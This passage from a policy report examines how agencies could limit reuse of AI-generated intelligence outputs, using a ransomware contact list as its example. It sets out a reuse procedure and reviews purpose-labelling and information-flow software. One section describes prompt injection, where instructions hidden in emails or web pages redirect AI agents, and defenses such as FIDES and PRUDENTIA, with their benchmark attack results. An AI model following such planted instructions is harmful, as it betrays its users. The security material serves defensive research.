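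The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so an office could not excuse profiling on the grounds that someone else had collected the data lawfully or that an approved task had produced the list. But the ban covers only the use of AI, so an officer who took 30 names from a model's list and investigated each by hand could argue that he had used no AI himself. The bill also forbids using AI "solely" to monitor protected activities such as protest, and an official who added a second reason might avoid that ban.

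Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to addressing the ransomware problem because its restrictions would also apply to intelligence support that the Pentagon gives other agencies. A Pentagon office barred by law from profiling protesters would also be barred from doing so for another department.

In June, Senator Elissa Slotkin expected the Senate's defense bill to include her limits on military AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still urged Congress to put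 robust limits in the bill.

Just Security asks Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models perform and how they affect Americans, and to demonstrate that the limits on retention, masking and searching still work when models are in use. This would give overseers evidence to check, but it would not determine which reuse is acceptable.

### A procedure for reuse

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis, drawn mostly from Section 702, with changes where the FBI's record showed a weakness. In the example, an FBI cyber squad ran the approved task. The approval allowed the squad to identify the ransomware group's members and helpers and disrupt their attacks.

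| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Covered outputs | The rule applies to anything the task produces about an identifiable person, and to every copy or later document that uses it |
| Stated purpose | The approval names the problem, the offices that may work on it and the kinds of action they may take |
| Test for reuse | An office that wants the output shows which kind of use it is proposing and meets the conditions for that kind |
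| Approval for a changed purpose | The approving body, or a lawyer it appoints from outside the requesting office, decides; a judge decides if the office wants to investigate an American |
| Record of each use | The user writes down which entries he saw and why; the record includes refused requests |
| Expiry date | An output expires with the data behind it or after one year, whichever comes first, unless someone justifies keeping a particular entry |
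| Audit | Auditors check every use for a changed purpose, sample other uses from each office and test whether expired outputs are really gone |
| Recall | If an entry is wrong or the agency should not have held its source, every recipient must delete it and correct any work that relied on it |
| Periodic review | Each year the approving body examines the uses, refusals and violations, then renews, narrows or ends the task |

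The use rules cover all 400 accounts, not just the 30 known to belong to Americans, because some of the other 370 may belong to Americans whom nobody has recognized. The rules do not cover a statement that the group contacted "about 400 accounts", because it identifies no one.

The test for reuse separates three kinds of use:

- **Same purpose.** An office named in the approval wants to do the work the approval describes. It needs no new permission but must record the use.
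- **Protective use.** An office wants only to warn or help the people in the entries it receives. A lawyer from outside that office can approve this on the same day, and nobody may use the released entries against those people.
- **Changed purpose.** Any other use needs full approval. The office must show that the government could lawfully have gathered the same information for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. It must also have facts about each person, from outside the list, that suggest the entry will help.

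The condition about intrusive means comes from the German court's test, and the condition about each person comes from the FBI's 2021 guidance on batch jobs. Protective uses are treated separately because the German test works poorly for benign requests.

For every kind of use, an analyst must open the original messages and confirm the model's claim before anyone acts against a person. The agency must also keep the exact output that the office received. Just Security notes that a model may give materially different answers to the same question, so an auditor who reran the task might get a different list.

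Recall works better for facts than for predictions. If the model wrongly recorded that an account had contacted the group, checking the messages can reveal the mistake. If it predicted that a person would help the group and he never did, the prediction may have been wrong, or something may have changed his mind. Just Security makes the same point about models that flag possible attackers. Predictions about people should therefore not be available for a changed purpose, because nobody could tell when to recall them.

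### Four requests for the ransomware list

**A follow-up on the same group.** Two months after the task, the group locks a hospital's files. The cyber squad wants to know which of the 400 accounts were in touch with the group that week. The body approved this purpose, so the squad records the use and continues. If it also wants to search raw Section 702 data for one of the Americans, it must still meet the query standard, because the use rule applies in addition to the querying rules. The squad must read the messages before it treats anyone as an accomplice, because if two of the 30 Americans are accomplices, opening files on all 30 would put 28 other people under investigation.

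The squad itself could evade the rule by stretching the meaning of "the same group". Ransomware groups break up and come back under new names, and the squad can reasonably follow the members. After several changes, though, it could be using the list against people who had no connection with the original group. The squad should have to report each successor group to the approving body, which could then object.

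**A warning to American victims.** A different FBI office wants to warn the Americans on the list. This is a protective use, so a lawyer can approve it that day. The office should receive only the accounts that appear from the messages to belong to victims, with the details it needs to warn them. If it received all 30, it might warn an accomplice, which would tip off the group.

The ban on using these entries against the victims matters because a company that paid a ransom to a group under US sanctions may have broken the law. An investigator who wanted to build a sanctions case could help deliver the warning and ask, in a friendly way, whether the company had paid. If the company told him, the government could say it had learned this from the company and not from the list. The best protection is to send people who do not investigate payments, and to record who went.

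**An inquiry into an unrelated violent crime.** Detectives investigating a fatal shooting ask whether the victim or their main suspect appears on the list. The approver should refuse because the detectives have no facts connecting either man with ransomware, even though murder is serious enough to justify intrusive methods. The FBI's homicide searches were improper for much the same reason. If the detectives found messages on the victim's laptop showing that he had negotiated with the ransomware group, the crime would no longer look unrelated, and the approver could release the victim's entry. Searching the list to investigate an American suspect would need a judge's approval.

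In an emergency, such as if the suspect were holding a hostage, the detectives could immediately see an entry that might help and justify doing so in writing within two days. If the approver then disagreed, the agency would recall the entry.

A detective with a friend on the cyber squad could avoid these rules by phoning to ask whether a name is on the list. Even a yes or no answer is a use and should be recorded, but that depends on the friend's honesty. An access log would show that the friend opened the list, but not whom he told.

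The friend could also volunteer the entry as evidence of a crime. FISA requires minimization procedures to allow such evidence to be shared, so the approving body could not forbid this for Section 702 information unless Congress changed the law. But the approving body could require the sender to explain what the entry proves about the shooting, and being on a ransomware list would seldom prove anything about it.

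**A check on protest organizers.** An office that studies foreign influence wants to compare the list with the names of people organizing a series of marches. The approver should cross out every reference to the protests and see whether any facts about each person remain. None do here, so the approver must refuse the request, and no senior official may override the refusal. This test is stricter than a ban on requests made "solely" because of protest. If the office had evidence that one organizer rented servers to the ransomware group, the request would pass the test for that person alone.

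The office might get the information without asking for the list. In an example from Just Security, someone asks a model who is organizing a protest and gets a name without typing one. If the model could also read the outputs of the ransomware task, an analyst might use the list without knowing it existed. So the rule must cover which outputs a model may read as well as which ones people may open.

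A senior official who wants the check could also pressure the approver. An approver outside the requesting office is in a better position to refuse, but less so if the same official controls both offices. That is a strong reason to give a judge the decision about Americans.

### Objections and replies

A broad purpose could make the procedure pointless. If the approved purpose had been "protecting the country from foreign threats", the cyber squad could have shared the list for almost any intelligence work, and the protest office would have had a much better argument. Britain's secret list of purposes raises the same concern. Before accepting a purpose, the approving body should ask its drafters for realistic requests that it would exclude, and reject the wording if they cannot name any. At the yearly review, the record of refusals would help show whether the purpose had limited anyone. However,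 narrow purposes produce more requests, and an approver who receives forty a day will probably read them less carefully than one who receives four.

Exceptions could do similar damage. The procedure already releases information in emergencies and, under FISA, as evidence of crime. Officials will sometimes claim an exception too readily. Each exception should release single entries to named people for a limited time, much as prosecutors now get access to raw messages. The agency should also count the exceptions, since counting revealed the FBI's growing use of its own exceptions for crime searches. But a false claim of emergency would still get the information to the person who wanted it, even if the agency later recalled the entry.

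Agencies may also argue that an output is exempt by calling an index "processing", a search a "filter", or a list finished intelligence rather than raw. The procedure is meant to prevent this by defining outputs by where they came from, regardless of form. An office that believes an output is exempt must tell the approving body before using it.

This definition may well be too broad. In a few years, almost every intelligence report could contain something from an earlier AI task, and staff would ignore a rule that applied to everything they read. The rule needs a limit, and the most natural one is to stop covering a fact once someone has established it from an independent source and recorded how. An agent could easily exploit this limit, because once he has learned from the list where to look, he may find another source in an afternoon. Dated records would let an auditor check whether he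 opened the list before he found the other source, in which case he could not claim that his discovery was independent.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. The 30 Americans will probably never learn they are on the list, so they cannot complain about its use. The public may not know the task exists, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies from the government's inventories of AI uses.

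Someone else would have to complain for the people on the list. The approving body could appoint a lawyer with access to the records to argue for them, as the FISC does with its outside advisers. Protected channels like those in Schiff's bill would let staff report misuse, and agencies could publish the number of requests, refusals and recalls. These measures would help, but they all depend on people inside the system, and the government can still withhold what those people find, as it has withheld the FISC's March 2026 opinion.

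The last objection is delay. Ransomware can lock a company's network within hours, so a warning that arrives a week later is of little use. The FBI's slow approvals of some sensitive searches show that delay is a real risk. Under the procedure, the cyber squad can continue its own work without waiting, and in an emergency it can act before the paperwork is done. The approving body can also prevent some delays by approving foreseeable uses in advance. It could easily have foreseen that a ransomware task would find victims, so the next approval should include warning them among its purposes.

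Most of the remaining delay would fall on offices that have no specific facts about the people they ask about, which is largely intended. It will sometimes hold up an investigator who turns out to have been right, because people often cannot tell which fact matters until they see it. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen.

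## Technical enforcement of purpose limits on outputs

A reuse procedure works only if people notice that a file is subject to it. Software could help by attaching the allowed purposes to the ransomware list and checking them whenever someone opens, copies or combines it. Most of the parts for such software already exist. They are good at tracking where information goes, but much worse at establishing why someone wants it.

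### Comparing declared and allowed purposes

*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a design for company databases. Each data item has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. To access an item, a user declares a purpose, and the system compares it with both sets.

The purposes form a tree in which general purposes branch into specific ones. Permission for a general purpose covers everything below it. A prohibition overrides any permission and blocks both the more general purposes above it and the more specific ones below. Suppose the ransomware list allows "cyber defense" but prohibits one branch of it, "investigating ransom payments". An officer who declares "warning victims", a different branch, gets access, but one who declares only "cyber defense" must be more specific, because that purpose includes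 the prohibited one.

Requiring users to declare a purpose does not force them to be truthful. Byun and colleagues' system checks only whether the user's role permits the declared purpose. If a member of the cyber squad declares "warning victims" and then looks up whether his neighbor's company paid a ransom, the query still passes. The FBI's court-order requirement had the same weakness. A false declaration leaves a record, but an auditor needs a reason to doubt it.

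*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that most systems treat a purpose as an identifier with no meaning. Its framework also checks whether the user can achieve the declared purpose. This would stop an officer who claims to be warning victims but has no authority to contact them, though not one who has that authority and abuses it.

### Testing a log against a plan

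Tschantz, Datta and Wing point out in a poster on their 2012 paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, that earlier systems assumed an oracle had already labeled people's actions with purposes. Their earlier paper, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), had proposed a definition that an auditor could test. An action is for a purpose if the person chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. The plan may fail, and the action need not be the only way to succeed. But if the person could leave the action out and still get the same result, it was not for that purpose.

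Their main example is a physician who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. The hospital lets him send records to his practice only for treatment. In their model, an X-ray allows an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise he must send it to the practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns 12 points, and points lose value with each step of delay. The value of following a plan σ from a situation q is:

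V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) × V(σ, q′)

Here σ(q) is the plan's action in situation q, r is the immediate reward, t gives the probability of each next situation q′, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount for delay. The best plans for treatment have the highest value. If γ is 0.9 and the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points, counted from the moment he takes the X-ray. Sending the record to his practice first reduces this to 0.9 × 0.9 × 12 = 9.72, so the best plans for treatment never include sending the record after a clear X-ray.

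The auditor works out every sequence of actions that a best plan could produce and looks for the logged sequence among them:

- If the log shows a clear X-ray followed by a transfer, nothing matches. The physician broke the rule.
- If the log shows an unclear X-ray followed by a transfer, it matches a plan for treatment. But a physician who only wanted the fee would have done exactly the same, so the auditor cannot tell.

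Tschantz and colleagues conclude that proving compliance is practically impossible, although the auditor can sometimes prove a violation. The reverse is true for a rule that bans one purpose and allows the rest. If the log could not have come from a plan for the banned purpose, the person complied with the rule. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether they did.

The same test could apply to the ransomware list. After the attack on the hospital, the cyber squad wants to know which accounts contacted the group that week. A sensible plan would be to filter the list by date, open the matching entries and read the messages behind them. Software could flag an officer who instead opened the entry for an account that had been silent for two years. He might have a good explanation, and the definition is too strict, since honest investigators do not always choose the best plan. The test would also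 not catch an officer who opened a matching entry for work and then told a friend about it.

Someone would also have to decide how many points each step of an investigation deserves, which is much harder than for an X-ray because investigators often follow hunches. So the test is more useful for choosing which uses a human auditor should examine than for blocking uses automatically. It may suit AI agents better than people, since software can record every file an agent opens and every search it runs.

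*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), a follow-up by the same three researchers, extends the account from actions to the use of information. This is closer to the problem of the list, where the officer may be entitled to take every step and what matters is how he uses what he learns. For cases that cannot be settled from logs, the 2011 report favors rules against conflicts of interest. A hospital can require a second opinion before a physician refers a patient to his own practice, and the FBI can similarly send people who do not investigate ransom payments to warn the victims.

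### Allowed purposes for derived outputs

An AI task seldom returns its source documents unchanged, so the software also needs a rule for what the task produces. The natural one is that an output may serve only the purposes shared by all its inputs and by the task itself:

P(output) = P(task) ∩ P(document 1) ∩ … ∩ P(document n)

P stands for a set of allowed purposes, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Suppose a model summarizes three documents for a task whose approval covers cyber defense:

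| Input | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|
| Document 1 | Cyber defense, counterterrorism |
| Document 2 | Cyber defense |
| Document 3 | Cyber defense, visa vetting |
| Task | Cyber defense |
| **Summary** | **Cyber defense** |

A visa office may read document 3 but not the summary, which could reveal what is in documents 1 and 2. Without this rule, the office could get the contents of document 2 by asking for a summary of documents 2 and 3. If the approval had covered only counterterrorism, the four sets would have no purpose in common, and nobody could use the summary. In that case, the software should refuse the task or run it on document 1 alone.

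Meta (2025) applies an equivalent rule in its data warehouse, where data that a program derives must be at least as restricted as the data it came from. The rule applies over any number of steps, so a summary of summaries inherits the limits of those summaries and their sources.

If an output can be used only for purposes that all its source documents allow, it can lose purposes as information is combined but never regain them. If 99% of an agency's documents allow counterterrorism, a summary of 100 documents chosen at random would keep that purpose only about 37% of the time, and a summary of 500 less than 1% of the time. Meta calls this problem "label creep".

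Language models make it harder to track which data an output depends on. An ordinary program that adds up one column of a table has clearly not used the other columns. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes precise tracking through a language model as an open problem, so for safety an output must take on the restrictions of everything in the model's context, even a message that had no effect on the output.

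To narrow this down, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) has the agent identify which sources it used for each new item, such as a calculated average. This produces more useful labels, but a mistake by the agent would remove a restriction that should have stayed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and then has the model answer again with only those messages, so anything the first step left out cannot affect the second answer.

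Even with better tracking, someone must be able to relax a label. Saying that the group contacted "about 400 accounts" identifies nobody, but the rule would restrict that statement as much as the list. Meta lets engineers stop a label from spreading once they have transformed the data so that it is no longer sensitive, and it controls who may create, attach or remove labels. In a government agency, relaxing a label can amount to approving reuse, so it should require the same approval and be recorded in the same way.

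Labels should not be relaxed automatically just because an answer is very short. The system of Costa and colleagues can apply looser rules to a yes or no because an attacker can hardly fit harmful instructions into one bit, but that reasoning does not extend to privacy. A yes or no to "Is this man on the ransomware list?" may give the detective all the information he or she wanted.

### Information-flow systems for AI agents

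Several recent systems apply labels like these to the information handled by AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, files and web browsers. The systems were designed mainly to address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. One label records whether information came from a trusted source. Another records who may read it, and these sets of readers combine as purposes do. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

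FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It stores an email's text under a name such as "email 1", and the planner can pass that name to a tool without seeing the text. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the email and writes one. Before any important action, ordinary software checks the data's labels and blocks the action if it would break the rules.

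*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner called PRUDENTIA that takes the labels and rules into account, so it can look for a way to finish the job without breaking them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole email, so that an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, where one short instruction can start many programs. The system tracks which files and network addresses each command uses. It stores the labels with the files, so the labels still apply when someone opens a file in a later session.

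Two of the tests in the table, AgentDojo and WASP, are standard. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) accounts, and 36 goals for attackers. WASP plants attacks on simulated websites.

| System | Successful attacks | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | On AgentDojo, 152 against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES | Completed tasks fell from 75% to 59% for office work, 70% to 41% for travel, 99% to 53% for banking and 93% to 48% for Slack |
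| PRUDENTIA | On WASP, 15% to 61% against an unprotected agent, depending on the model and site, and none against PRUDENTIA | On AgentDojo with one model, it completed 73% of tasks with about 19 human approvals in total; FIDES completed 76% with about 37 |
| FLOWSH | None in 19 attack cases | Compared with a permissive sandbox, completion fell by 7.9 percentage points on office tasks and 9.7 on command-line tasks, while approvals per completed task fell by factors of 5.8 and 22.5 |

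The loss of usefulness probably shrinks as models improve. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a better reasoning model. The security results are strong but depend on correct labels. For the AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the attacks used it, but an agency would not know in advance which fields attackers would use. The benchmark may also have become too easy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its own agent and a rival system both resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks even with the label rules switched off.

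None of these tests shows that a system can enforce a purpose. All three systems trust the user and try to protect him from outsiders, but the user may be the one who misuses the ransomware list. When a rule blocks an action, the system asks the user whether to go ahead, so an officer who wanted to send the list to a friend could approve his own request. An example policy from Kim and colleagues goes further and lets data leave if either the source is trusted or the recipient is an allowed reader. This makes sense for someone managing his own files, but an agency would have to require an allowed reader in every case and send approval requests to somebody else. That person might not read them carefully, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests, according to company figures that Kim and colleagues cite.

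An agency could replace the sets of readers with sets of purposes, because FLOWSH accepts any label that comes with a rule for combining labels. The software would then correctly label the summary of the three documents as only for cyber defense. But it would still have to compare that label with a purpose someone had declared.

Two other designs come closer to enforcing purpose limits. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that limits which tools the agent may use. According to the paper, the certificate does not prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose. *Purpose IR* (2026) limits what an agent may keep after a task. A model may have to read whole conversations to find the ransomware group's contacts, but it could be allowed to save only the accounts and dates, not a victim's remarks about his health. This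 would leave less to reuse later, though the accounts would remain.

Meta has the largest working example of purpose limits. Meta (2024) says it used to check purposes at individual points in its code, but engineers had to keep auditing those checks as the code changed. Now labels travel with the data, and the system blocks any program whose purpose does not fit. Integrating the system took years, and a single new rule can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Much of Meta's processing consists of programs that run repeatedly for a fixed purpose, so colleagues can examine them in advance. An intelligence agency would often lack this advantage because its analysts make up questions for a model on the spot.

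### Where information escapes the labels

When a model paraphrases the list inside the system, the new text inherits the list's label, whatever its wording. But if an officer reads an entry on one computer and types it into a document on another, the new file carries no record of where the text came from. FLOWSH gives files without such a record a default label. A strict default would make ordinary documents hard to use, and a loose one would let the retyped entry be sent anywhere.

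Logs can still help because they record who opened the entry before the document appeared. If the agency recalls the list, it can also search its files for the 400 account addresses, which people tend to copy exactly. That search would not find a sentence that mentions only "the hospital's negotiator in Cleveland".

Labels on an output cannot track what an analyst remembers from it. An auditor might see in a log that an analyst read an entry on Monday and searched for the same person in an unrelated case on Wednesday, and would then have a reason to ask why. If the entry is recalled because it was wrong, the analyst can be notified and stop relying on it, but will still know what it said.

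**What an agent's actions reveal.** FIDES tracks the information an agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent that screens job applicants orders an extra check only for people on the ransomware list, a clerk who sees the extra checks can guess who is on it. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing the log of checks with the list. A recall could cancel the checks, but the clerk would still suspect that those applicants are on the list.

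**Model weights and indexes.** An agency might train a model on the outputs of earlier tasks. Meta's system passes the training data's label on to the model, so a spam filter trained on messaging data stays subject to the limits on that data. This is safe but can restrict too much, because one restricted list in the training data could restrict a model that hundreds of people use for other work.

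Removing the list after training is difficult. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, found no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable cost. The most dependable remedy is still to retrain the model without the list or restore a copy saved before the list was added. Training records can show which models need this, but no log can show which of a model's answers drew on the list.

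A search index is much easier to correct than a trained model. It normally holds a separate entry for each document, and software can delete that entry if it has kept the link to the source. An agency that wants its models to use earlier outputs should therefore index those outputs rather than train on them. The notes that AI agents keep between tasks are harder to correct than an index but easier than a trained model. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that as these notes accumulate, they become less connected to their original purpose and harder to delete.

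FLOWSH can hold back changes to files until someone approves them, and discard them if nobody does. It cannot take back information that has reached another computer, so it checks network requests before sending them. Its labels are part of the file system, not the text, so a file that someone emails to another agency would ordinarily arrive without its label. The other agency would need software that can read the same labels. Even within Meta, some systems still relied on the older kind of check in 2024.

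The agency can send a recall notice to anyone who received the list through an approved channel, because the log records the recipients. But if an officer photographs the screen with his phone, the log records only that he opened the list, which his job may have required, and the agency has no record of whom to notify.
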